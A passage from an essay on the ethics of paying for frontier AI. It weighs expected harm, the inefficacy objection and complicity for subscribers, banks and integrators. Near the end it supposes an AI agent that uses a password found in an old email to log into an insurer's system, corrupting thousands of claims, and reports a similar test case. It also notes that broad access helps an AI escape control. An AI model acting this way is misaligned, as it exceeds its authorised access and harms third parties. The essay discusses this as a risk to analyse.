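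The comparison with hiring is also imperfect because many developers have motives besides sales. A hired killer would normally leave the victim alone if nobody paid him. Some AI researchers want to build powerful AI for its own sake, or because they think their company will build it more safely than others would. Customers may determine how quickly these people can build it without being the reason they want to.

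How closely buying access resembles hiring the developer also depends on what the buyer asks for. A bank that signs a contract for models that haven't been trained yet gives the developer a more definite reason to train them than a subscriber who pays for this month's service does. If the contract demands rapid improvements in the abilities that make frontier models dangerous, the bank is even more like the woman who wanted her stump removed. But a bank that would be content with today's model, and says so in the contract, is mostly like someone buying bread.

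The same is true of subscribers, though they have less influence over what the developer builds. One customer paying $20 a month may want help with her letters and be glad if the developer slowed down. Another paying the same amount may switch to whichever company has released the most capable model and leave any company that paused, so only the second customer gives developers a reason to keep racing.

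## Can a purchase be wrong if it makes no difference?

A customer who would leave any company that paused gives developers only a very small reason to keep racing. If she cancelled tomorrow, her developer would almost certainly train the same models on the same schedule and take the same precautions. According to what philosophers call the inefficacy objection, even if buyers together help to cause great harm, that cannot make any single purchase wrong, because the harm would be just as great without it.

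In *Against Vibes Part 2*, William Bowman, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, applies the objection to AI. He argues that the AI industry does harm and that causing any harm, however small, is unethical. But he thinks a subscription causes none, because investors and debt fund the industry. He claims the industry would keep all its power even if everyone on Earth boycotted it. That is hard to believe of Anthropic, whose customers now pay enough to cover all its computing costs, but he may be right about a single subscriber. Bowman mostly refuses to pay anyway, though he doubts that his refusal has any direct effect.

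### Sunday drives and harmless torturers

Much of the philosophical debate has been about climate change. Sinnott-Armstrong (2005), in *It's Not My Fault*, considers someone who drives a gas-guzzling car just for fun. He goes through the moral principles that might forbid the drive and finds none that he can defend. He argues that climate change is so vast that it would be just as bad if the driver stayed at home. He allows that it is morally better not to waste petrol, and that people who regularly waste it should perhaps feel ashamed, but he denies that they have an obligation to stop.

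An example by the British philosopher Derek Parfit, however, suggests that an act can be wrong even if it makes no noticeable difference on its own. A thousand torturers have a thousand victims wired to a machine. Each torturer raises the voltage on every victim by an amount too small for anyone to feel, but together they cause terrible pain. Any one of them could say that no victim would have felt better if he had not taken part. If that excuse worked, it would work for all of them, and nobody would have done anything wrong.

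In *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), the American philosopher Shelly Kagan argues that the excuse is false. He simplifies the case to one victim and a thousand switches. With every switch off, the victim says he is not in pain. If no single switch made a difference he could feel, he would give the same answer after each one. But by the thousandth switch he is in agony, so at least one switch must have changed his answer. Each torturer therefore risks flipping a switch that hurts the victim.

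Not everyone accepts this proof, because words like "pain" are vague and the victim might hesitate for fifty switches before changing his answer. Buyers of AI don't need to settle this dispute, because everyone would notice a catastrophe that kills billions of people. If a purchase adds anything to the danger, it does so by making such a catastrophe slightly more likely.

### A small chance of a large harm

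Kagan's main example is a butcher who sells chickens from factory farms. The butcher orders another crate of 25 only after he has sold about 25 chickens, so most customers change nothing. But a customer who doesn't know how many he has sold has a one in 25 chance of triggering an order, which would make 25 more chickens suffer. The expected effect of buying a chicken is therefore that one more chicken suffers. Kagan doesn't know the real crate size, but it doesn't affect the result. With crates of 100, the customer would have a one in 100 chance of making 100 more chickens suffer.

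Whether a purchase makes a difference depends on the day's total, not on the customer's place in the queue. If 67 people buy a chicken, the butcher orders two crates, as he would have done for 66, so none of the 67 makes a difference, including the fiftieth. If exactly 50 people buy one, each of them makes a difference, because he would have ordered one crate fewer if any of them had stayed away. A customer still has one chance in 25 of belonging to a group whose size is a multiple of 25, so the expected effect is the same.

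An AI developer might work in a similar way. Suppose it rents another $1 billion of computing each time its yearly revenue grows by $1 billion. The woman's $240 has about one chance in 4 million of triggering the next rental, so in expectation her purchase adds $240 of computing.

In *Emergence and Incremental Impact* (2020), Richard Yetter Chappell uses similar reasoning against a later paper in which Sinnott-Armstrong and Ewan Kingston claim that individual emissions never make a difference. He points out that a harmful quantity of gas consists of many small quantities. If the gas had to reach some minimum quantity to do the harm, then whoever's emissions brought it to that minimum made a difference.

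The British philosopher John Broome reaches the same conclusion about Sunday drives without relying on thresholds. Broome, in *Against Denialism*, argues that each person's emissions may do harm and certainly do *expected* harm, meaning the size of each possible harm multiplied by its probability. The steps go roughly like this:

1. The atmosphere is chaotic, so a small change now can lead to entirely different weather in a few decades.
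2. A Sunday drive will therefore cause some storms and prevent others. Some people will die who would have lived, and others will live who would have died.
3. Nobody can know whether a particular drive will do good or harm overall, so drivers have to judge it by its expected results.
4. More greenhouse gas makes things worse on average, so the drive does harm in expectation.

Broome's *Writings on Climate Change to 4 November 2024* tentatively estimates that an average American's emissions shorten other people's lives by six or seven years in total if the world responds very weakly to climate change, and by about half a year if it responds moderately strongly.

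Bakshi (2023), in *Against Broome's "Against Denialism"*, objects that this argument would also forbid people to take a breath they could skip, since breathing out releases carbon dioxide. But plants recently took that carbon from the air, so breathing adds almost nothing to the total. Bakshi says Broome cannot give this answer because Broome considers only expected harm. Yet the source of the carbon surely affects how much harm to expect. Bakshi also points out that staying at home changes the weather too, but it does not make the weather worse on average.

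Like Broome's driver, a buyer of AI does not know what effect her purchase will have. Her money might help pay for an AI system that escapes control, or for the safety researcher who notices the problem in time. On Broome's approach, she only needs to know whether payments like hers make a catastrophe more likely on average.

### Slack in the system

Kagan admits that his argument fails for a customer who knows that the butcher is far from placing his next order. Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that real customers are often in that position. He imagines Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells the leftovers to a neighbour as stove fuel. Richard has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000 a month. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. Because there is a threshold, it takes some number of customers,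 on average, to make him print more. But someone who knows his sales record can be almost certain that buying one T-shirt will not change how many he prints.

Budolfson thinks ordinary supply chains contain similar slack. Unsold meat goes into dog food. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and budget allow, and a one-cent change in price does not alter their plans. He concludes that the expected effect of one purchase can be far below the average effect per purchase, and often close to zero. He adds that a customer whose purchase has no effect on the farm's revenue cannot be supporting the farm.

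That last point doesn't apply to an AI subscriber, because she pays the developer directly and so raises its revenue. In her case the slack comes later, between the developer's revenue and its spending on training. A company with more than $100 billion in the bank has a buffer much like Richard's spare T-shirts, so one subscription may not change that spending.

Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, accept Budolfson's conclusion about the T-shirts but deny that the chicken industry works like Richard's basement. Farms plainly respond to large changes in demand. By one estimate, if Americans bought a million more chickens, farmers would raise about 760,000 more. The increase is smaller than a million because the extra demand raises the price, so some other customers buy less. If a million purchases together have that effect, they cannot all have an expected effect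 far below 0.76 of a chicken.

A customer could still hope that her purchase is one of those that make no difference. To be confident of this, she would need to know roughly how far total sales were from the next threshold. Isaacs and his colleagues generously suppose that she is 95% sure of the year's total to within 20 million chickens out of 9.6 billion, and calculate that her purchase would still add at least 0.68 of a chicken. Waste doesn't necessarily stop her purchase from making a difference either. A shop that always orders a thousand more chickens than it expects to sell will throw a lot of meat away, but it still orders more when it expects to sell more.

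AI buyers know even less about where the thresholds lie. Even OpenAI does not know its own future revenue very well. Its quarterly performance ran nearly 20% below its internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). A subscriber can hardly be sure that she is far from the point at which the company would order more chips. But this reply to Budolfson also depends on evidence that large changes in demand affect production. Economists have measured that effect for chickens, but there is no comparable figure for how much a developer's training budget changes with its revenue. If investors are willing to cover any shortfall, it may not change much.

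### How many deaths might a subscription cause?

A rough formula shows what the expected-harm argument would imply for AI:

Expected deaths = (payment ÷ developer's yearly revenue) × pass-through × added probability of catastrophe per doubling of capability spending × people at risk

Capability spending is what the developer spends on making its models more powerful. Pass-through is how strongly that spending responds to revenue. If pass-through is 0.1, a 10% rise in revenue leads to a 1% rise in capability spending. The formula also assumes that added risk is proportional to added spending, so if doubling the spending adds one percentage point to the probability of catastrophe, a billionth of a doubling adds a billionth of a percentage point.

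OpenAI's revenue was still running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026. Nobody has measured the other inputs, so these values are illustrative: a pass-through of 0.1, an added probability of 0.01 per doubling, and a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people alive.

- The woman's $240 is 4.8 billionths of OpenAI's yearly revenue.
- With a pass-through of 0.1, her payment raises capability spending by 0.48 billionths.
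- That adds about 4.8 trillionths, or one in 200 billion, to the probability of catastrophe.
- Multiplied by 8 billion people, the result is about 0.04 expected deaths a year, or one for every 26 subscribers.

The bank's $2.4 million a year would come to about 380 expected deaths. OpenAI's revenue might also grow: Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue gap came from 'OpenAI's own investors'*, reports that the company expected to reach a rate of $70 billion by the end of the year, which would lower the woman's figure to about 0.03. The other inputs matter much more, because any of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

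| Input | Starting value | Expected deaths if ten times lower | Expected deaths if ten times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.1 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Added probability per doubling | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| People at risk | 8 billion | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| Developer's yearly revenue | $50 billion | 0.4 | 0.004 |

A catastrophe that killed one person in ten would kill 800 million of the world's 8 billion people. The number of people at risk could reach 80 billion only if it included people who have not been born yet. $240 is a larger share of a small developer's income than of a large one's, but doubling a small developer's spending would probably also add less danger.

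If the pass-through, the probability and the number of people are all ten times too high, a subscription causes about 0.00004 expected deaths a year. If they are all ten times too low, it causes nearly 40. For comparison, American roads kill about 40,000 people a year, and the country has more than 200 million drivers, so an average driver accounts for a little under 0.0002 deaths a year, including drivers' own. A year's subscription therefore causes about 200 times as many expected deaths as a year's driving under the starting estimate, but fewer under the lowest one.

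It is uncertain whether the woman's subscription raises or lowers the risk, as well as by how much. Suppose her developer is more careful than its rivals, and doubling its spending would lower the probability of catastrophe by 0.01 by taking business from reckless companies. Her subscription would then save 0.04 lives a year in expectation. The pass-through could also be negative, if she is a heavy user on whom the developer loses money. A buyer who thinks it 60% likely that her money adds to the danger, and 40% likely that it reduces it by the same amount, should lower her estimate from 0.04 expected deaths a year to 0.008.

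So the formula can't be used to calculate how many people a subscription kills, but it does show that "my $240 is too little to matter" is a weak defence on its own. The payment is tiny, but the number of people at risk is enormous, and the two roughly offset each other. To defend herself, a subscriber has to argue that her money has almost no effect on what developers spend, that extra spending adds very little danger, or that the extra spending makes the world safer.

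### Should such a tiny probability count?

She might also object to using a probability as small as one in 200 billion in an expected-value calculation. Expected-value reasoning gives even the smallest probability its full weight, which can lead to strange results. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. The expected winnings are infinite because there is always a tiny chance of a gigantic prize, yet hardly anyone would pay much to play. Bakshi mentions Monton, who discusses such cases and argues that it is irrational to take such small probabilities into account, and Wilkinson, who defends counting them.

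Ignoring tiny probabilities is sometimes sensible. If a stranger in the street threatened to destroy the world unless you gave him $240, you would keep your money without estimating the odds. But his threat is far-fetched, and an AI catastrophe is not if the developers' own warnings are roughly right. The woman's contribution is tiny only because so many other people are paying too.

About 200 million subscriptions like hers would make up OpenAI's revenue. On the illustrative figures, they would together add one in a thousand to the probability that everyone dies. If each subscriber may round her own share down to zero, then nobody has any reason to avoid a risk that would alarm everyone if one person were imposing it. Rounding down therefore seems a mistake when many people face the same choice. A better objection to the estimate of her share is that its inputs are guesses.

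### A cost is not yet a broken negative duty

Suppose the figure of 0.04 were exactly right and a charity could save one life for every $6,000 it received. If a man spends $240 on concert tickets instead of giving it to the charity, 0.04 more people die in expectation, the same number as for the woman with the chatbot. Most people would say that he has at worst neglected a positive duty. The formula cannot distinguish his choice from hers because it measures how many more people die, not how their deaths come about.

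Showing that only the woman breaks a negative duty requires a further argument, that paying a developer enables harm whereas keeping money from a charity does not. A pure consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, doesn't need that argument and would tell her to cancel if that would have the better expected results. Anyone else needs both the argument and the formula, because a tiny expected harm may be too small to forbid even if it is the woman's own doing.

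In another paper, Budolfson argues that familiar rules against harming others are not enough to answer the inefficacy objection. He suggests that part of the answer is how essential the harm is to the act. Like the comparison with the baker, this factor would count more heavily against a customer who pays in advance for the next model than against one who is content with today's.

### Helping without making a difference

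Julia Nefsky, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, doubts that expected harm can explain what is wrong in all such cases. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), Chappell reports Nefsky's observation that people often have only an extremely small chance of making a difference, or a chance of making only a very tiny one. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), Nefsky summarises her own proposal that an act can help to bring about a result even if the result would be the same without it.

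She explains the idea with another of Parfit's examples. Ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in the desert, and ten thousand people nearby have a pint of water each. These people can pour their pints into a cart that will carry the water to the men, who will share it equally. One pint gives each man an extra drop, too little for him to feel. Someone who pours in her pint still seems to be helping to relieve the men's thirst.

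Not every contribution helps. Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, describes two starving hikers and a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 each and gives no change. An extra quarter that cannot buy another bar is useless to them, even though it adds to the money in the machine. Nefsky also imagines a machine, set up by Bill Gates, that will fill the water cart to the top whatever anyone else does, so adding a pint achieves nothing. She calls a case open if the outcome still depends on what people do, and closed if, as with the cart, it no longer does.

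The same reasoning can apply to helping to cause harm. If the chance of an AI catastrophe depends partly on how much money customers give developers, the case is open, and a subscriber may be helping to bring the catastrophe about even if her $20 would never make the difference. If investors would replace every dollar that customers withheld, they would be doing what Gates's machine does, and her payment would be superfluous. Nefsky's account therefore still depends on the disputed question of how developers fund their work. But it makes the buyer's question easier. She doesn't have to estimate the tiny effect of her own $240, only whether customers' money will help determine how the race goes, and it probably will.

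The account is less helpful about how much this matters. James Fanciullo criticises it in *What Is the Point of Helping?*, and his title captures an obvious worry. If the men will be exactly as thirsty without the extra pint, it is not clear why anyone should give up her own water to add it. Nefsky can reply that if everyone reasoned like this, the cart would leave empty. That seems right, but it does not tell an individual how to weigh a small amount of help against a large sacrifice. A subscriber who gives up a convenience sacrifices less than one who gives up a tool she needs for her job, and Nefsky's account does not say how large a sacrifice is too much to ask.

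Some people think it can be wrong to contribute even in a closed case. Nefsky mentions the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George turns it down, a less scrupulous chemist will take it, and the weapons will be at least as bad. Many people feel that he still has a strong reason to refuse. Nefsky treats this as a separate problem, because the reason cannot be that refusing would help prevent the harm. Likewise, a subscriber who is convinced that investors would replace her money may have no effect on what the developer does and still have a reason not to be one of the people paying for it.

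## Are buyers complicit in what developers do?

A customer who stops paying only because she doesn't want to be one of a developer's funders is worried about complicity. To be complicit is to be responsible for contributing to, or joining in, a wrong committed mainly by someone else. The Irish Examiner's *Quit ChatGPT now, your subscription is bankrolling authoritarianism* makes this accusation in its headline, though the article was about OpenAI's politics, not catastrophe.

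Enabling harm is not enough to make someone complicit in it. A shopkeeper who sells a crowbar to a burglar enables the burglary, but he is complicit only if he knew, or should have known, what the crowbar was for. People may also be complicit even if their help made no difference. In 1894 an Alabama court considered the case of a judge named Tally, whose brothers-in-law were setting out to kill a man. Tally wired a telegraph operator not to deliver a message warning the victim. Nobody could show that the warning would have saved him, but the court thought it enough that Tally had deprived him of "a single chance of life".

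In *Causeless complicity*, Kutz (2007) argues that Tally may not have caused the death, but was an accomplice because he did the kind of thing that can help a murder and meant it to help. Kutz also discusses Larkin, a New Zealander who overheard men planning to rob a liquor store and stood watch outside without telling them. Larkin arrived too late, but Kutz thinks he would have been an accomplice if he had come in time, even if the men had never needed him.

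Both men wanted the crime to succeed. American law generally requires such a purpose for complicity, whereas English law, as Kutz described it in 2007, required only that a person know their act would tend to help. No court will try someone for subscribing to a chatbot, but philosophers disagree in a similar way about whether a subscriber is complicit. Some ask whether she has joined the developer's project, and others ask whether she knowingly helps it.

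### Joining the project

Under Kutz's Complicity Principle, people who intentionally take part in a group's wrong are accountable for it, "independently of the actual difference" they make. His main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. No single crew's bombs made a significant difference to the destruction, but every crew set out to take part in it. They could do so without wanting the city destroyed. Katz (2023) explains in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy* that a man who opposed the raid and flew only to avoid a dishonourable discharge would still have joined in.

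Employees often reply that their own job is small and innocent. Kutz imagines Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory who works on technology that the Defense Department funds and will probably use in weapons. She says that she only works in the lab. Kutz answers that her work there makes sense only as part of the department's project. Pauer-Studer (2018), in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, objects that this answer depends too much on psychology, because some people can easily separate their job from its purpose in their minds. For Pauer-Studer, what matters is whether Miriam's description of her job is coherent, given the aims and rules of the institution she works in.

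Either version would cover an engineer who says he only designs the cooling for a developer's data centres, but neither seems to cover the woman with the chatbot. She can describe what she is doing completely and coherently as paying for help with her letters, without mentioning the next model.

David Schwartz, whose book on ethical shopping Katz discusses, counts buying clothes as part of the same collective activity as making and selling them, because that activity exists for the sake of the buyers. Katz replies that a shopper buys a dress because she wants one, not to organise the production of dresses at a profit or to help anybody else do so.

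Martin (2014), in *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming*, suggests that shoppers join one another instead. Companies take little notice of individual customers but respond to groups of them, and a person who buys a factory-farmed chicken joins the group that signals demand for it. Someone who splits a restaurant bill with meat-eating friends also gives money to the meat trade, but does not join that group. Katz objects that shoppers have no shared goal. Martin can answer that they don't need one, because in her view it is enough that each buyer knows, or ought to know, what the group's purchases signal. But that makes the group much like walkers who wear a path across a lawn, and Martin still has to explain why each member is responsible for what they all do.

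Kutz would probably not count most subscribers as participants. In *Problematic Accountability* (2010), he accepts that people who pollute are not intentionally taking part in a collective act of pollution, so his principle lacks its usual basis in their case. Most subscribers are like the polluters in this respect. The exception is a customer who pays in order to hasten superintelligence, because she has adopted the developer's goal.

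### Helping without joining in

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor and humanitarian worker, and Robert Goodin, a political philosopher, argue that people can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even if they neither join in it nor share its purpose. For example, a dealer might contribute to the theft of a painting by being ready to sell it, if the thief would not steal it otherwise. When two people carry out a wrong together, Lepora and Goodin count both as main wrongdoers. They count merely pardoning a past wrong as less than complicity, because it contributes nothing to the wrong.

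In *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, Holly Lawford-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, applied this theory to people who buy clothes made in sweatshops. Many garment workers in Bangladesh worked 14 to 18 hours a day, and a building collapse there in 2013 killed at least 657 people. She holds that anyone who calls shoppers complicit has to show both that the shoppers are not something worse than complicit and that they meet the conditions of a plausible theory of complicity.

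Lawford-Smith denies that consumers are the main wrongdoers and companies merely their accomplices. The argument for that view is that companies make whatever people will buy, but Lawford-Smith replies that consumers as a group cannot decide anything. If one of them announced that "we" should stop exploiting the poor, another could reasonably ask who "we" are. An individual shopper can decide what to buy, and her purchase will occasionally trigger an order, but any injustice she causes in this way depends on how the company treats its workers.

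Shoppers also do not commit the wrong jointly with the companies, since they neither agree to it nor help plan it. Lawford-Smith allows an exception for a few very influential customers, such as buyers of haute couture.

She first rejects Kutz's theory of complicity. She imagines Manu, who wants to clear a park so that his workmates can play rugby. He shouts at some picnickers, kicks their plates and spits in their salad. Kutz's theory seems to imply that the rugby players are accountable for the spitting, because Manu did it for the sake of their game. The theory could be changed to avoid this, but it still would not cover shoppers, because they do not intend their purchases to contribute to injustice.

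Lepora and Goodin's theory does better. Some shoppers condone the injustice, in effect forgiving it, and some connive at it by deliberately overlooking it, as someone might let a friend's racist remark pass. But these charges don't apply to everyone, because a shopper may have other reasons for buying the shirt, such as a tight budget. Lawford-Smith thinks a more basic kind of complicity does apply to everyone. If each purchase has one chance in a hundred of triggering an order, a regular shopper can expect to trigger one for every hundred purchases.

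She concludes that consumers are complicit, but not that they must always boycott. When there is no ethical alternative, avoiding complicity may be impossible or too much to ask, and consumers might instead owe some effort to improve conditions.

Katz would count more purchases as contributions, including those that make no difference. Suppose ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No thrower made a difference, but it would be strange to say that none of them helped to kill him. On this view, a subscriber contributes even if investors would have replaced her money, because the developer spent hers.

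### Scoring three buyers

Complicity comes in degrees, so showing that buyers contribute to a wrong doesn't settle how much blame they deserve. Lepora and Goodin judge a helper's blame by four factors: the badness of the main wrong, the helper's responsibility, the size of the contribution, and how far the helper shares the wrongdoer's purpose. They multiply the badness of the wrong by the size of the contribution. Sharing the purpose makes the helper more blameworthy, but as *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity* points out, a helper who doesn't share it at all can still be to blame.

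A helper's responsibility for another person's wrongdoing depends on whether she acts voluntarily, knows that she is contributing and knows that the other person is doing wrong. Contribution has six elements. The first is centrality, which is how likely the help is to be essential and how much of the wrong depends on it. The others are how close the help is to the wrong, whether the help can be undone, whether it is repeated, whether the helper takes part in the planning, and whether she and the wrongdoer respond to each other.

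The scores below, from 0 to 10, are rough judgements about the woman with the chatbot, the bank with 10,000 accounts and the company selling software to dentists. They assume the developer is wrongly imposing a serious risk.

| Factor | Subscriber | Bank | Integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badness of the developer's wrong | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Acts voluntarily | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Knows that paying contributes | 5 | 8 | 8 |
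| Knows that the developer does wrong | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Centrality | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Closeness to the wrong | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Hard to undo | 8 | 9 | 8 |
| Repeated | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Part in the planning | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Mutual responsiveness | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| **Contribution (average of the six rows above)** | **3.5** | **4.7** | **4.8** |
| Shared purpose | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The bank and the integrator score higher on knowledge because they have staff who can investigate, and higher on responsiveness because a developer is more likely to listen to them. The integrator shares more of the developer's purpose, since its product improves whenever the model does. Even its score for shared purpose is modest, though, because wanting better models doesn't mean wanting recklessly built ones.

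Lepora and Goodin suggest a weighted average for contribution, and here the six elements have equal weight. This gives the woman three-quarters of the bank's score, which is hard to believe because she pays one ten-thousandth as much. Most of her points come from paying every month and being unable to get the money back once the developer has spent it, so someone who sent the developer a penny a month would score about the same.

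Different weights would help, but the problem is the averaging. Repeating a contribution matters because it increases the total, and a very small contribution is still small after twelve repetitions. Lawford-Smith uses the average and expects shoppers to score highly. Katz instead holds that a smaller contribution makes the wrong less bad, so a shopper who makes a tiny contribution to slavery does something only slightly wrong.

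Katz's reading seems better, but it reopens the earlier dispute about how much a payment adds to the danger. The idea of complicity shows that a purchase can count against a buyer even if it makes no difference, but not how much it counts.

Katz thinks people also have reasons to avoid complicity that don't depend on its effects. A woman who hates slavery and knowingly buys a slave-made dress damages her own integrity. She also shows some disregard for the slaves, even if they never find out. These reasons could help explain why George should refuse to work on chemical weapons. But Katz considers such disregard a kind of offence, not a clear moral wrong, so it is less serious than breaching a negative duty.

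### From T-shirts to AI

By the time a shopper buys a T-shirt, the mistreatment of the person who sewed it is over. She can only overlook that wrong and encourage the next one. An AI subscriber pays while the developer is still deciding how to train its next model, so it is more natural to call that payment a contribution. Lepora and Goodin judge contributions by what people could expect beforehand, whether or not the wrong later occurs, which means their theory applies to the risk of catastrophe without much adjustment.

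Lawford-Smith's argument from repeated purchases is harder to apply to AI. It divides global injustice into many small injustices, such as a particular worker's unpaid overtime, and a regular shopper will probably trigger some of these during her life. An AI catastrophe doesn't divide up like this. The woman in the earlier example has one chance in 4 million a year of triggering an extra rental of computing, so she could expect to wait 4 million years to trigger one. Before then, she contributes at most to the level of risk or, in Katz's broader sense of contributing, to the developer's income.

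Garment workers are also particular people who can say what they want, and many would rather keep a bad job than lose it, so a boycott could hurt them. People who might die in an AI catastrophe do not depend on the subscriber's payments for their wages, though some may hope that AI will cure their illnesses. A T-shirt buyer can therefore sometimes say that the people she is supposed to be wronging would be worse off if she stopped, but an AI subscriber usually can't.

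A customer of frontier AI is in danger herself, unlike someone who buys sweatshop goods. This makes it less plausible that she places little value on other people's lives, since she is also risking her own. But this is a weak defence, because a drunk driver also risks his own life, and his passengers and pedestrians can still complain that they never agreed to the risk.

### What excuses a buyer?

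Katz imagines a woman who buys from a fair-trade website that secretly resells dresses made by slaves. She contributes to slavery, but she becomes complicit only if she finds out and keeps buying. However, buyers can be complicit without being certain. Martin thinks that ignorance does not excuse people who ought to know what their purchases signal.

According to *Moral Responsibility for Distant Collective Harms*, critics of consumer complicity reply that it is just bad luck if an innocent purchase contributes to a harm far away. This is a fair defence for someone who buys a phone containing minerals from an unknown mine. It helps an AI subscriber less, because she pays the developer directly and its warnings about the danger have been in the news. Her best claim to ignorance is that she doesn't know what effect her money has. If she has read and reasonably believes that investors will fund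 the developer anyway, she doesn't know that she is contributing to the danger.

If blame depends on knowledge, people who worry about AI have less excuse for buying it than people who don't. *Cancelling GPT subscription* describes how its writer, who thought that AI might cause human extinction, came to regard paying OpenAI while holding that belief as "unjustifiable". A customer who has honestly concluded that the danger is imaginary may be mistaken without being complicit, but one who avoids reading about it so that she can keep her chatbot has a much worse excuse.

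Most people have to rely on experts. In *What would stop you from paying for an LLM*, a ChatGPT subscriber recalls reasoning that smarter and better-informed people with similar views thought OpenAI was "not a horrible place". The subscriber later cancelled, partly because two of those people had left and raised the alarm. It was sensible to give weight to better-informed people's judgement both when it favoured OpenAI and when it did not. But experts who stay at a company do not necessarily think it is safe. Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he gave his warning, and some people stay because they hope to reduce the danger.

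Relying on an authority is a better excuse if the authority is independent and has examined the right question. Kutz describes memoranda that American government lawyers wrote after 2001, arguing that harsh interrogations were legal. He thinks the memoranda, though poorly reasoned, gave officials political cover and a possible defence in court that they had reasonably relied on official advice. A bank that accepts the developer's own assurances about safety has a similarly weak excuse. It could more reasonably rely on a regulator that had inspected how the developer trains and contains its models, but not on one that had checked only whether the chatbot protects customers' data.

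Dependence on AI is sometimes a good excuse. An employee who uses a chatbot because her manager requires it is not the buyer, and she might lose her job by refusing. A freelance translator may pay for her own subscription because she cannot otherwise work fast enough to pay the rent. Lawford-Smith accepts that a very poor shopper may be excused for buying a sweatshop T-shirt, and the translator's case is similar. Katz likewise thinks a mother on a low income might permissibly buy her daughter a slave-made dress for her first day at school if the ethical one costs three times as much. He leans towards saying she should buy the ethical dress if she could easily afford it, though he is not sure.

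By this standard, the woman who uses a chatbot for letters and tax forms has little excuse, because she could write her own letters. Businesses should also ask how much of their dependence they have chosen. The software company may be unable to drop its supplier this month without abandoning the dentists who rely on it. That excuses it for a while, but the excuse weakens if it keeps building products that make leaving harder.

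### Does blaming buyers let companies off?

Some critics of the AI industry object to focusing on buyers' complicity. *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* (Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado, 2025) argues that moralising about individual AI use draws attention away from companies and governments. It compares this moralising to criticising the climate activist Greta Thunberg for using plastic bottles. It also complains that companies put disclaimers on misleading chatbots and leave users to check the answers. The legal scholar Francine Banner makes a broader complaint about complicity in the subtitle of her book, *Why We Blame Each Other Instead of Systems*.

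Blaming buyers does not leave less blame for developers, so an objection on that ground is mistaken. As the case of Pogge's two factory owners showed, one party can bear more responsibility without another bearing less. A developer that recklessly endangers everyone is no less reckless because its customers knew about the danger.

Maitra and colleagues make a better argument, that attention is limited even if responsibility is not. They cite studies of climate debates in which talk of individual responsibility often crowded out talk of political change. They do not deny that users bear some responsibility, and they respect people who refuse AI. But they worry that companies and governments will treat users' responsibility as a reason to do less.

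Blaming users risks taking pressure off developers, but that depends on what people do with the blame. QuitGPT told subscribers that they were funding OpenAI, but it also made demands of the company and kept its executives in the news. Mocking a colleague for asking a chatbot to write an email puts no pressure on OpenAI.

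## Do enterprise customers and integrators owe more than subscribers?

An employee who asks a chatbot to write an email has much less influence over OpenAI than the bank that pays for her account. The bank chose the supplier and signed the contract, and it decides what its staff may use the model for. A software company that builds a model into its product decides even more, including which computer systems the model can reach.

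The table compares the woman with the chatbot, the bank and the dental software company. The software company is assumed to have 2,000 dental practices as customers and to spend $50 a month on the model for each.

| | Subscriber | Bank | Software company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly payment | $240 | $2.4 million | $1.2 million, and more with each new customer |
| Expertise | Whatever she reads in the news | Lawyers, security staff and a purchasing department | Engineers who work with the model every day |
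| Bargaining power | None beyond leaving | Can negotiate before it signs | Little while it is small |
| Alternatives | Writing her own letters | Rival developers, simpler software or more staff | Another model, after rebuilding and retesting its product |
| Control over the model | Her own requests | Which staff use it and for what | Which tools, data and people it can reach |

The bank pays 10,000 times as much as the woman, but that buys chatbot access for 10,000 people. If each account adds as much danger and does as much good as hers, the bank's purchase is no harder to justify than hers. The size of the purchase matters more for what the bank should find out. A day of reading incident reports might take time worth as much to the woman as a year's subscription, whereas the bank could pay an analyst to read them for a month for less than 1% of its bill.

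The bank is also more likely to make a difference. If, as in the earlier example, a developer rents computing power $1 billion at a time, the bank has about a 1 in 400 chance of triggering a rental, compared with 1 in 4 million for the woman. And a developer that would ignore her complaints might answer the bank's questions to win the contract.

### Harm through the product

The software company's control over its agent gives it a responsibility that doesn't depend on paying a developer. Suppose the agent answers the phone for a dental practice. A man rings with a swollen jaw and a fever, which can mean a spreading infection that needs treatment the same day, and the agent books him in for three weeks later. The company used the model to answer his call and failed to make it pass such calls to a person. If he ends up in intensive care, he has a complaint against the company even if the model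 was free or its developer was very careful.

When a customer pays a developer, the developer's staff still have to decide to do something dangerous. Nobody at the dental practice or the software company made a further decision to send this man away. The company might say that the model decided, but an employer who puts an untrained temp on the phones without instructions can't blame everything on the temp. The company can break the ordinary negative duty not to injure people through carelessness, whether or not paying a developer counts as doing harm.

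Integrators might also add to the risk of catastrophe by giving AI systems more access than they need. An AI system trying to escape human control could do more with thousands of companies' mailboxes, passwords and payment systems than it could from a chat window. One booking agent would add very little to this danger, but a whole industry that routinely gave agents unnecessary access would add more.

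### Who pays for the damage?

Suppose a dentist tells the agent to get 40 unpaid insurance claims settled by Friday. The insurer's website keeps rejecting them because of a formatting fault. The agent searches the practice's mailbox and finds an administrator's password in an old message from one of the insurer's technicians. It logs in and alters the claims database so that the 40 claims go through, which corrupts 3,000 claims from other practices. The insurer spends $90,000 on repairs. One of Anthropic's models did something similar during a test.

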